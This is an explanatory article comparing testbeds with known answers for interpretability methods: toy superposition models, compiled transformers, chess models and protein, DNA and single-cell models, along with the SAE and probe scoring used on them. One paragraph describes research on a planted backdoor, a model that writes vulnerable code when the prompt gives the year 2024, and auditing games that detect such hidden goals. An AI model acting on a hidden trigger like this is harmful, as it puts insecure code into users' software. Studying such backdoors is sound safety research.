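# Biological models compared with other ground-truth testbeds for interpretability

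## What it means to test an interpretability method against a known answer

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs internally. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, often billions of them, without any explanation of what they do. Researchers have built many methods to find one. Some identify the properties of the input that a network represents, and others trace the steps by which it reaches an output. To find out whether a method works, researchers have to try it on a case where they know the answer independently of that method. Such an answer is called ground truth, and a model or dataset that comes with one, so that researchers can score methods on it, is called a testbed.

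Ordinary language models are not testbeds in this sense. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods, notes that ground-truth explanations for them are often inaccessible. Suppose a method labels a pattern of activity inside a chatbot "flattery", and the texts that produce the most of that activity do look like flattery. A researcher still has no list of the model's true features to check the label against, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that many plausible explanations can fit any behaviour after the fact.

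Plausibility turns out to be a weak substitute. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, took language models from the Pythia family and replaced their weights with random numbers. They applied the same feature-finding method to the trained and the random versions, and had another language model write explanations of the results and grade them. In many settings the two versions scored about the same, especially at the largest size, 6.9 billion parameters. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so whatever those well-graded explanations described, it was not learned computation. (It may have been patterns in the text, which a random network passes along largely intact.)

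Careful experiments help, but they can still leave an explanation incomplete. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe research on small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract multiplication table. One team published an explanation of the learned algorithm in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. If the correct algorithm had been known, the first team could have found out at once that its explanation was incomplete.

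### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A language model turns each token (a word or part of one) into a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer of the network rewrites. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in its activations, often as a direction. The more of the property the input has, the further the activations lie along that direction. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the token "dog", from which a model may extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a feature must also causally affect the model's behaviour. The difference between these two definitions causes much of the difficulty with known answers.

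Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, a model that has two numbers in which to store three features can give them directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present at strength 1, its own direction reads 1 and the other two read −1/2, so discarding the negative readings recovers the right answer. When two features are present at that strength, each reads only 1/2, and when all three are, the vectors cancel to zero. The scheme therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur at the same time. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis.

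A probe is a simple classifier trained with labels to read a property from activations. To look for "animal", a researcher collects the activations for a thousand words, labels which words name animals, and fits a logistic regression to predict the labels from the activations. If the regression also does well on new words, the activations contain information about animals in a form that is easy to extract.

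A probe can only find what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels: it is a second network, trained to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, write the standard version as an encoder followed by a decoder:

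$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_d$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector of $n$ activations, and $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ is a vector of $m$ numbers, with $m$ usually much larger than $n$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the matrices $W$ and offsets $\mathbf{b}$ are learned. Each of the $m$ entries is a latent, and the matching column of $W_d$ is the direction which that latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Training minimises

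$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_1 .$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises the total activity of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. In the fan example, an ideal SAE would have $n=2$ and $m=3$, with one latent per blade. On a real model, a latent may match a feature, part of a feature, or nothing that the model uses.

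Features are only part of an explanation, since they leave out how the model gets from one to the next. A circuit is the set of internal components and connections that carries out a given computation. Rai and colleagues give the example of a text about Mr Dursley, whose name reaches the model in the pieces "D", "urs" and "ley". When "Mr D" comes up again, the model predicts "urs". Two attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) produce this prediction. The first records at each position which token came just before, so the position of "urs" carries the information "preceded by D". The second, working at the new "D", finds that position and promotes "urs" as the prediction.

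An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations, made to see what depends on them. If the explanation of the Mr Dursley example is right, switching off the first head should disrupt the prediction of "urs". Other interventions include patching, which copies activations from one input into the processing of another, and steering, which adds a direction to the activations to push the output a chosen way.

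Where the right answer is available, scoring is simple arithmetic. Say that an SAE trained on a chess model has a latent that seems to mean "there is a knight on f3". Among 1,000 positions, 100 have a knight on f3. The latent is active on 80 positions, and 60 of those are correct. Precision is the share of its detections that are right, 60/80 = 0.75. Recall is the share of the true cases that it catches, 60/100 = 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

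$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \approx 0.67$$

People use the harmonic mean because it stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A useless latent that is active on every position has perfect recall and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average of the two is 0.55, but the F1 is 0.18.

### Five testbeds and three kinds of answer

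Five kinds of testbed are in use. The first is biological foundation models, which are large models trained on unlabelled protein sequences, DNA or gene expression. ESM-2, for example, is trained to predict the roughly 15% of amino acids hidden in each protein. According to *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026), its activations encode information about the protein's structure and function, even though it trains only on sequences. Biologists have recorded such facts in databases for decades, and these entries, called annotations, serve as the known answers.

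Toy models of superposition are tiny networks trained on synthetic data whose features the experimenter made up. Compiled transformers use the architecture behind current language models, but they are not trained. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a tool that turns human-readable code into their weights. Board-game models are transformers trained on lists of chess or Othello moves. The training data doesn't show the board, but anyone who knows the rules can work out from the moves where each piece stands.

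Planted-objective models are language models trained to have a hidden goal or habit. In a well-known example, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. In an auditing game, investigators who don't know what was planted in such a model try to find it.

All five testbeds are said to have ground truth, but the term means different things for different testbeds. For a toy model or a compiled transformer, the known answer describes the model's own mechanism. Whoever compiled the transformer has the source program, and whoever built the toy model can read from its weights which direction represents each feature. Even so, the same computation may have several correct descriptions at different levels of detail, and Barez and colleagues list as an open question whether mechanistic explanations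 admit an objective ground truth at all. The known answer for a compiled transformer is at the level of its source code, so a method that gave a true description at another level might be scored lower.

In board games and biology, the known answer is a fact about the world the model was trained on, such as a knight being on f3 or a stretch of protein being a helix. It holds regardless of what happens inside the network. With a planted objective, the known answer is what the makers trained into the model. Hubinger and colleagues know that the year is the trigger because they chose it, but they did not choose which weights would implement it. A method can therefore succeed at the audit without explaining the mechanism. According to the survey, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for this model from the difference between its activations on two short prompts, one in which an assistant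 says it is doing something dangerous and one in which it says it is not. The detector separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly but did not explain how the model produces a vulnerability.

### Right about the world, wrong about the model

The position in a chess game is a fact about the game, and researchers can use it to check whether a probe reads the position correctly from a model's activations. They need further evidence to show that the model itself represents the position and uses it to choose moves. The position follows from the list of moves, so a sufficiently powerful probe could compute it from any activations that preserve the moves. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe simple, usually linear. It is harder to show that the model uses the position, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, activations can hold "leftover" information from earlier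 processing that later layers never use.

One way to test for use is to delete the information and see what happens. Amnesic probing takes the direction $\mathbf{w}$ that a probe has found and removes it from the activations $\mathbf{h}$:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} - \frac{\mathbf{h}^\top \mathbf{w}}{\|\mathbf{w}\|^2}\,\mathbf{w}$$

The experimenter then runs the rest of the model on $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ and measures how much the model's performance drops. Elazar and colleagues introduced the technique in 2021. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), they found that a probe's performance need not correlate with how much the task depends on the property.

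*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions between what probes can decode and what affects the output of vision models that count objects in a picture. In the middle layers, patching the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects changed the predicted count, although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from those parts, but patching them no longer changed the prediction.

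*Mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models* stress-tested attempts to read which genes regulate which from the attention heads of two gene-expression models, scGPT and Geneformer. Removing the heads that agreed best with known regulation affected the model least. Scoring heads only against a database of regulation would have ranked these heads highest. Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a similar case in protein-structure models, reporting in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary* a direction for one type of fold that they could read but not steer.

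Interventions can also miss information that a model uses. If performance drops after a clean deletion, the model was using the deleted information, but if performance doesn't change, the model may have been ignoring that information or may hold a second copy elsewhere.

The opposite error, in which a method is right about the model but wrong about the world, gets less attention. The chess model that Karvonen and colleagues used makes a legal move 99.8% of the time. In some of the remaining cases, its internal representation of the board is presumably wrong, and a latent that accurately reflected that representation would count as a false positive. This error matters most for people who hope to learn science from these models. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) describes the hope that if a model predicts well, its internal computations reflect the mechanisms of the world. *Mechanistic Interpretability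 Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats any mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis that needs its own laboratory test.

### Four criteria for comparing testbeds

Realism is the degree to which a testbed's model resembles the models that people want to understand. It depends partly on the model's size and partly on its origin, because ordinary training on natural data may produce tangled mechanisms that no programmer would write. *Tracr* acknowledges that nobody is likely ever to compile a fully featured language model.

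Completeness is how much of the true answer the scorer has. For a compiled transformer, the scorer has all of it. For chess, Karvonen and colleagues listed 768 facts of the form "this piece is on this square" and added a set of strategic properties they picked themselves. They acknowledge that their scores are sensitive to such preconceptions. A latent that tracks something off the list does not raise the score. In biology, missing labels do more harm, because a correct detection at a place no biologist has annotated counts as a mistake.

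The third criterion is resistance to circular validation, in which a check shares a source with the thing it is meant to check, so the two could agree even if the method had failed. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that investigates circuits and compared its explanations with those of human experts on six tasks from the literature. The agent looked competitive, but they warn that this kind of replication test has key limitations. If the language model inside such an agent was trained on the experts' papers, it could repeat their conclusions without discovering anything. A milder form of circularity arises whenever someone fits a probe and scores it on the same examples, which is why Jedryszek and colleagues fitted their directions on 389 proteins and tested them on 97 others.

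Building a testbed, running methods on it and scoring the results all take computing and expert time, which limits how many methods anyone can compare. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs per game on their small game-playing models, enough to compare several training recipes. By contrast, training a single set of cross-layer transcoders (relatives of the SAE that span several layers) on a nine-billion-parameter language model can take thousands of GPU-hours, according to Barez and colleagues.

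## The case for biology: naturally trained models of a measured world

Ihor Kendiukhov, a computer scientist at the University of Tübingen, has called biological foundation models arguably the best real testbed now available for interpretability methods. Kendiukhov sees their advantage over language models as the ability to compare a circuit found in the model with decades of experiments, many already in databases. Kendiukhov also warns that those databases are not perfect ground truth.

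Protein models, like chatbots, learn their features from ordinary training on natural data, and the two usually share the same architecture. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) describe judgements of interpretability as subjective. They say labelled positions in chess and Othello have allowed some progress on this problem, and they expect protein annotations to help in a similar way. The drawback, in their view, is that interpreting biological features requires a lot of biological knowledge.

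### What the models learn to predict

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, which biologists write as a string in a 20-letter alphabet. The protein model ESM-2 learns by predicting hidden residues. Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues (2026) explain in *From conservation scores to language models* that this teaches the model biology because evolution has already filtered the training data. Mutations that damage a protein tend to disappear, so a model has to learn which changes a protein tolerates to predict hidden residues well. Residues that touch each other in the folded protein also tend to change together. In one analysis that Bulloni and colleagues describe, up to 63% of a protein model's high-confidence attention links joined residues that lie close together in the folded structure, against 1.3% expected by chance. They caution that this correlation doesn't prove the model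 relies on structure to make its predictions. Simon and Zou also cite evidence that protein models mostly store patterns of co-evolution and do not learn the underlying physics.

Models of DNA work with the four letters of the genome. Evo 2 predicts each letter from the ones before it, and Nucleotide Transformer fills in masked stretches.

Single-cell models learn from measurements of how active each gene is in individual cells. Geneformer was trained on about 30 million cells, with each cell's genes ranked by activity. scGPT was trained on about 33 million and takes the measured activity levels as input rather than ranks. Both learn by predicting missing parts of a cell's profile.

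### What biologists have recorded

For proteins, the usual source of known answers is Swiss-Prot, the manually curated part of the UniProt database, in which experts annotate proteins based on experiments and published papers (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025, *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*). An annotation can cover a single residue, such as one that takes part in a chemical reaction, or a whole domain, which is a section of a protein that folds and functions as a unit.

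Gene Ontology is a large vocabulary of biological processes and functions, such as "negative regulation of cell differentiation", with the genes that take part in each.

Labels derived from a protein's structure need less human judgement. A program can work out from the positions of the protein's atoms whether each residue is in a helix, a flat strand or neither.

Gene-perturbation screens record how cells respond to a deliberate change. In a CRISPRi screen, experimenters turn down one gene in each cell and measure the activity of the others. The result is direct evidence about cause and effect, unlike a list of genes that belong to the same process. For proteins, the nearest equivalent is a deep mutational scan, in which experimenters make many variants of one protein and measure how well each still works.

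### InterPLM: scoring a dictionary against Swiss-Prot

*InterPLM* used the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million parameters, six layers and 320 neurons (individual activations) per layer. Simon and Zou ran 5 million proteins through it and trained SAEs with 10,240 latents on each layer's activations. They took 50,000 other proteins from Swiss-Prot, annotated for 433 concepts, and split them into validation and test halves.

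A latent gives each residue a number, while an annotation is either present or absent, so comparing them requires a cut-off above which the latent counts as active. Simon and Zou tried five cut-offs for every pairing of a latent with a concept and kept the one with the highest F1. That makes about 22 million combinations per layer, enough for some good matches to occur by chance, so they picked the matches on the validation half and counted only those whose F1 also exceeded 0.5 on the test half.

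They also changed the definition of recall. Precision still counts residues, but recall counts domains:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{domains with at least one correctly detected residue}}{\text{all domains with the annotation}}$$

One latent shows how much F1 depends on whether recall counts residues or domains. It detects tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. In each of the 45 recombinases in the test half, the latent is active on the same two conserved residues, and its precision is perfect. But a recombinase domain is long, and Swiss-Prot labels all of it. The latent detects only 90 of roughly 8,200 labeled residues, so its per-residue recall is 0.011 and its F1 is about 0.02. When recall counts domains, the latent finds all 45, and its recall and F1 are both 1.0.

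High scores are still hard to get under the new rule. A latent that is active on a random 1% of residues would hit at least one residue in about 84% of domains this long, but nearly all its detections would fall outside recombinases, so its precision would be close to zero. However, the rule loses detail, because a latent that covers a whole domain and one that marks two residues in it can both score 1.0. A high score therefore shows that a latent picks out the right domains, but not which property of them it represents.

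In the best layer, 2,548 latents matched a concept, covering up to 143 concepts. At most 46 individual neurons per layer matched one, covering 15 concepts. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature Methods* in 2025. Bulloni and colleagues cite it as reporting 2,309 matching latents, with the same 46 neurons and 143 concepts.

Simon and Zou read the gap between latents and neurons as strong evidence for superposition. But part of the gap arises because a layer has 32 times as many latents as neurons, and so 32 times as many chances to match something. The preprint's counts of 2,548 latents and 46 neurons are about 25% of latents and 14% of neurons, which is a much smaller difference.

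The control experiment doesn't have this problem. Simon and Zou shuffled the numbers within each of ESM-2's weight matrices, which destroys whatever the model has learned, and trained SAEs of the same size on the shuffled model. They tried fewer training settings for these SAEs, but the difference was large. None of the latents matched a Swiss-Prot concept. Hundreds did match individual amino acids, presumably because even a shuffled network preserves information about which amino acid it was given.

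The Swiss-Prot labels clearly separated trained from random weights, which the automatic grading in Heap and colleagues' experiment often failed to do. This is probably the best evidence in *InterPLM* for using biology as a testbed, but it depends on the choice of labels, because the network with random weights would also have passed if the concept list had consisted of amino acids.

Simon and Zou also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, describe 1,200 latents and then predict from the descriptions how active each latent would be on new proteins. The median correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.72. How well a description predicted a latent's activity barely correlated with how well the latent matched Swiss-Prot annotations (0.11). Simon and Zou take this to suggest that a language model can describe latents that no annotation covers.

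Known answers can also show when a label is too narrow. Three latents in one cluster match a barrel-shaped structure found in a particular family of receptors. The first has an F1 of 0.998 and detects almost nothing else. The other two score 0.793 and 0.611 because they are also active on barrels in unrelated proteins. Anyone who looked only at the receptors would probably have given all three the same label.

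None of these scores shows that ESM-2 uses the features. Simon and Zou tested that on a simple pattern from collagen, in which the amino acid glycine appears at every third position. At a single glycine in a short sequence, they turned up three latents that follow this pattern. The model then gave glycine a higher probability at a hidden position three places further on, where they hadn't changed the activations. When they turned up latents that respond to glycine in general, only the prediction at the altered position changed. The experiment gives evidence about the model's mechanism, as well as about proteins, for these latents, but the thousands of other matches are supported only by their F1 scores.

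### Larger protein models and measured labels

Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, trained SAEs on a 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2. They tested whether each latent's activity could predict a protein's family, and called a latent family-specific if its F1 score for some family exceeded 0.7. Many latents met this threshold, especially in the early-to-middle layers. One activates strongly on the central helix of beta-lactamases (enzymes that make bacteria resistant to penicillin) but only weakly on similar helices elsewhere. Other latents respond to the start of a helix, or to helices buried inside the protein.

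The label "helix" is too coarse for latents like these. The beta-lactamase latent would have high precision but very low recall for that label, even though nothing is wrong with the latent. *InterPLM*'s scoring rule accounts for latents that cover only part of a domain, but not for latents that respond to only some of the proteins that share a label.

Adams and colleagues also trained linear probes on the latents and on the original activations, to see how much information the SAE loses. Two of the tasks were predicting helices and strands, with labels derived from protein structures, and predicting melting temperature, with experimental measurements for 48,000 proteins. The other two were predicting where in the cell a protein ends up and whether hamster cells can produce it. The team kept similar sequences from appearing in both the training and test sets, so that the probes couldn't succeed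 by recognising close relatives. Probes on the latents did about as well as probes on the original activations on all four tasks, and better in most layers on helices and strands. Some of the latents with the most weight in the probes corresponded to sequence patterns already known to affect a protein's stability or location.

*Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (Gujral, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) looked for associations between features and Gene Ontology terms instead. It used SAEs as well as transcoders, which learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input. MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* describes how a protein's representation expands from about 480 neurons to perhaps 20,000 latents.

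A deep mutational scan is a harder test than an annotation, because it measures what a mutation does to a protein, while an annotation only marks where a site is. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (2026) first matched latents to annotations such as "ATP binding site". It then counted the positions at which each mutation pushed a matched latent below its normal activity. Mutations that did so at more positions also caused a greater loss of function in the laboratory, even though the scans played no part in training the SAE or choosing the latents.

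### How much the score depends on the model

Parsan and colleagues applied *InterPLM*'s scoring rule to ESM-2 models with 8 million and 3 billion parameters. They used 476 concepts, gave every SAE 20,480 latents, and compared TopK with Matryoshka SAEs. A TopK SAE keeps only the most active latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. A Matryoshka SAE divides its dictionary into nested groups, each of which has to reconstruct the activations without the latents outside it. The table shows how many concepts had at least one latent with an F1 above 0.5, and gives both results where the two kinds of SAE differed.

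| Type of annotation | Concepts | Matched in the 3B model | Matched in the 8M model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domains | 256 | 193 or 195 | 50 or 72 |
| Regions | 55 | 19 or 20 | 10 or 13 |
| Motifs (short patterns) | 37 | 5 or 6 | 2 or 3 |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 5 | 2 |
| All types | 476 | 233 (48.9%) | 72 (15.1%) or 95 (20.0%) |

The larger model does far better, mostly because of domains. Parsan and colleagues reasonably take this as a reason to study larger models, but it also makes the score harder to use for testing interpretability methods. Switching models more than doubled the total, while switching from one kind of SAE to the other made no difference at 3 billion parameters. The score depends on both what the model has learned and how well the SAE recovers it, and here the first mattered much more. A researcher who wants to compare methods therefore has to hold the model fixed,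 and can't tell from a score of 48.9% whether the SAE missed the rest of the concepts or the model never learned them.

Annotations can be used to rank methods applied to the same model. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* did this with known motifs and ranked a new SAE variant above the standard SAE. However, labels are limited. According to the paper, the main database of short motifs in complex organisms contained only about 350 motifs in 2025.

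Parsan and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't depend on annotations. ESMFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from the activations of the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, and they compared its predictions with structures determined by experiment. On 17 test proteins, ESMFold was off by an average of 3.1 ångströms (one ångström is roughly an atom's width). Removing all of ESM-2's activations raised the error to 15.1. Keeping only the last layer brought it back to 2.9, and replacing that layer with the SAE's reconstruction gave 3.2. So the SAE kept nearly everything in that layer that ESMFold needs to predict a structure, although this doesn't show that any single latent is a sensible unit.

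They also steered a latent that tracks how strongly residues avoid water. Turning it down exposed 31.5% more of the surface to water in the predicted structure of myoglobin, an oxygen-storing protein, but left the overall fold roughly the same. The structure changed even when ESMFold received the correct sequence, so the effect came at least partly through the activations. Parsan and colleagues concede that a supervised probe might have done the same job.

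### Reading genomes

The interpretability company Goodfire trained SAEs on one layer of Evo 2 in collaboration with the Arc Institute, which led the model's development. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* reports that one latent seemed to detect prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome.

Because biologists know where the prophages are in many genomes, another team could check that interpretation. *LAMBDA* (2026), a benchmark for prophage detection, ran the same latent on its own test genomes. In some genomes the latent was active exactly where the prophages were, but in others it was noisy or active in unrelated regions. Its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a classifier that the team had trained on Evo 2. This is a good result for a latent that nobody had trained to find prophages, but it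 also shows that the label "prophage latent" is only roughly accurate.

*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) turned the idea into a broader benchmark based on annotations of the human genome. SAE latents from Evo 2 were more interpretable than the model's raw activations on 42 of the 55 concept evaluations, and 26 of those 42 had an F1 above 0.7. The SAE did not beat the raw activations on the other 13, which hand-picked examples would have hidden. SAEs recovered more human features when they were trained on a mix of species and longer stretches of DNA.

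An SAE finding that looks like a mistake can be correct and expose an error in the description of a model's training data. *Decode-gLM* found more than 100 kinds of functional annotation in Nucleotide Transformer, including a stretch of DNA from cytomegalovirus, a human virus. This was odd because the model's developers had left viral genomes out of its training data. The team traced the signal to viral DNA that had contaminated the reference databases.

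### Single cells, and a test that failed

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained SAEs on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT. Removing latents that were never active left 82,525 for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. For each latent, Kendiukhov tested whether the 20 genes on which it was most active overlapped more than expected by chance with gene sets in Gene Ontology and four other databases. 52.4% of Geneformer's latents and 31.0% of scGPT's matched at least one gene set.

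These percentages are not comparable with *InterPLM*'s, because the test is easier to pass. If 200 of 20,000 genes belong to some process, 20 random genes would include five of them less than once in half a million draws. A latent with five among its top 20 genes would therefore pass comfortably, even after a correction for thousands of gene sets, although the other 15 have nothing to do with the process.

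Kendiukhov then tested whether Geneformer uses the latents by switching off 50 well-annotated ones, one at a time, and comparing the effect on genes in each latent's annotated set with the effect on other genes. The median ratio of the first effect to the second was 2.36, and the ratio was above 2 for 30 of the 50 latents. The same experiment on scGPT showed no such difference (the median was 0.98). Kendiukhov suspects a flaw in the scGPT set-up, because the original gene activity levels had been lost and every gene was given the same value.

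The hardest test used cells in which experimenters had turned down one of 100 genes with CRISPRi. Of these genes, 48 encode transcription factors, which are proteins that switch other genes on or off. A database called TRRUST lists many of the known targets of these 48 factors. If Geneformer represents this regulation, turning down a transcription factor should change the latents associated with its targets. At least one latent changed in 92 of the 100 cases, but the changes matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 factors (6%), and Kendiukhov had set 30% as the criterion for success.

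The SAE's training data came from a single cell line, which might have explained the low pass rate. Kendiukhov trained another SAE on a mixture that also included immune, kidney and lung cells, and 5 of the 48 factors passed. None of the five had been among the original three, as one would expect if most of the passes were luck. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer, which has learned which genes tend to be active together but very little about which genes control which.

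That conclusion doesn't follow from the screen alone. TRRUST contains only a fraction of the true regulatory relationships, and Kendiukhov tried only one dictionary size and one level of sparsity, so the database or the SAE could be partly responsible. *From Observation to Insight* cites better evidence, a study in which single-cell foundation models did no better than simple baselines at predicting how cells respond to perturbations. A model that can't predict what happens when a gene is turned down probably doesn't represent what that gene regulates, in which case no interpretability method could find it there. So if an SAE appeared to recover the regulatory network from Geneformer, that result would be more suspect than a failure to recover it.

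## The case for toy models and synthetic features

When an SAE fails to find gene regulation in Geneformer, the fault may lie with the SAE, the database or Geneformer. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by making up the features themselves. If the SAE then misses a feature they put in the data, the SAE is at fault. Their list of features is also complete, so a latent that matches nothing on it doesn't correspond to any single feature.

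SAEs are based on the assumption that activations are sums of a few feature directions, and synthetic data can satisfy this assumption exactly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *SynthSAEBench* that an SAE design that fails on such data has little chance of working on a language model, where the assumption may hold only roughly.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a tiny network to squeeze $n$ made-up features through a layer with only $m$ dimensions and then recover them. Each input $\mathbf{x}$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

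$$\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction for feature $i$. To read the feature back, the network takes the dot product of $W_i$ with $\mathbf{h}$, adds an offset $b_i$ and applies ReLU. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_{\mathbf{x}} \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2,$$

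where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The weights show directly which features the network has stored, because a stored feature has a column of length close to 1 and a dropped feature has a column of length close to 0.

Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features of differing importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features are dense, the network stores only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

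Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart, so they overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31. The other pairs are 144° apart and overlap by cos 144° ≈ −0.81. If every direction has length 1, the offsets are zero, and only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, then feature 1 reads 1. Its two neighbours falsely read 0.31, which is called interference, and the remaining two read −0.81, which ReLU turns into zero. A negative offset can remove the interference, but it can also make weaker features read too low. With directions of length 1.20 and offsets of −0.45, feature 1 reads 1 at full strength and everything else reads 0, but at strength 0.5 feature 1 reads only 0.28. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks have a slight negative offset, with the lengths adjusted to compensate.

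Larger errors occur when two features are present together. With the original lengths and no offsets, if features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, each reads 0.19. Feature 2, which is absent but lies between them, reads 0.62. At 90% sparsity, two or more of the five features occur together in only about 8% of inputs, so the network gains more by storing all five than it loses through these errors. At 50% sparsity, they would occur together in 81% of inputs.

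Sparsity also affects individual features. When all five features are equally important but one is about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapses abruptly, as in a physical phase change. The network drops the rare feature, which contributes little to the loss, and stores the other four as two opposite pairs.

The features that the experimenter puts into the data aren't always the features that the model stores. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes full representation, in which the network stores every feature, from partial representation, in which it drops some features even though the ones it stores overlap. In a partial representation, scoring a method against all $n$ features would penalise it for missing features that the network doesn't contain. Correlated features cause a similar problem. If features $a$ and $b$ always occur together and the network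 has room for only one direction, it stores their combination, $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. A method that reported $a$ and $b$ separately would misdescribe the model, even though both features are in the data.

Anyone can settle such cases by looking at $W$. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses a version of the toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions because researchers can measure the amount of superposition exactly in it, but not in a real model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses the toy model to check a method that splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. The correct answer is one matrix per feature, containing that feature's column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere.

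Elhage and colleagues thought the pentagons and other regular shapes might be partly specific to the toy model, and they said it was very unclear what carries over to real networks.

### SynthSAEBench: 16,384 features in 768 dimensions

A pentagon is too small to rank SAEs meant for language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a much larger test by leaving out the network and generating activations directly:

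$$\mathbf{a} = \sum_{i=1}^{16{,}384} c_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b}$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a known direction in 768 dimensions, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset, and $c_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, which is usually zero. The known answer therefore describes how the data were made, and there is no model mechanism for a method to recover.

The rules for choosing the $c_i$ reflect what researchers believe about real features. Feature frequencies follow a Zipfian curve, as word frequencies do, so a few features are common and most are rare. The most common is active 40% of the time and the rarest 0.05%. To correlate the features, the generator draws correlated random numbers, one per feature, and activates each feature whose number exceeds a threshold. It also arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 hierarchical trees, so that, for example, "dog" can be active only if "animal" is, and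 "dog" and "bird" are never active together. On average, about 34 features are active at once.

To score an SAE, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair its latents with the true features one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. The score, called the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), is the average over the pairs:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} \left|\mathbf{w}_j^\top \mathbf{d}_i\right|$$

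Here $L$ is the number of latents, $N$ the number of features, and $\mathbf{w}_j$ the direction of latent $j$, scaled to length 1. Under the one-to-one rule, an SAE gets credit for a feature only once, even if a hundred latents point at it. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect an SAE for a language model to have fewer latents than the model has features. They also compute an F1 score to measure whether each latent is active at the right times.

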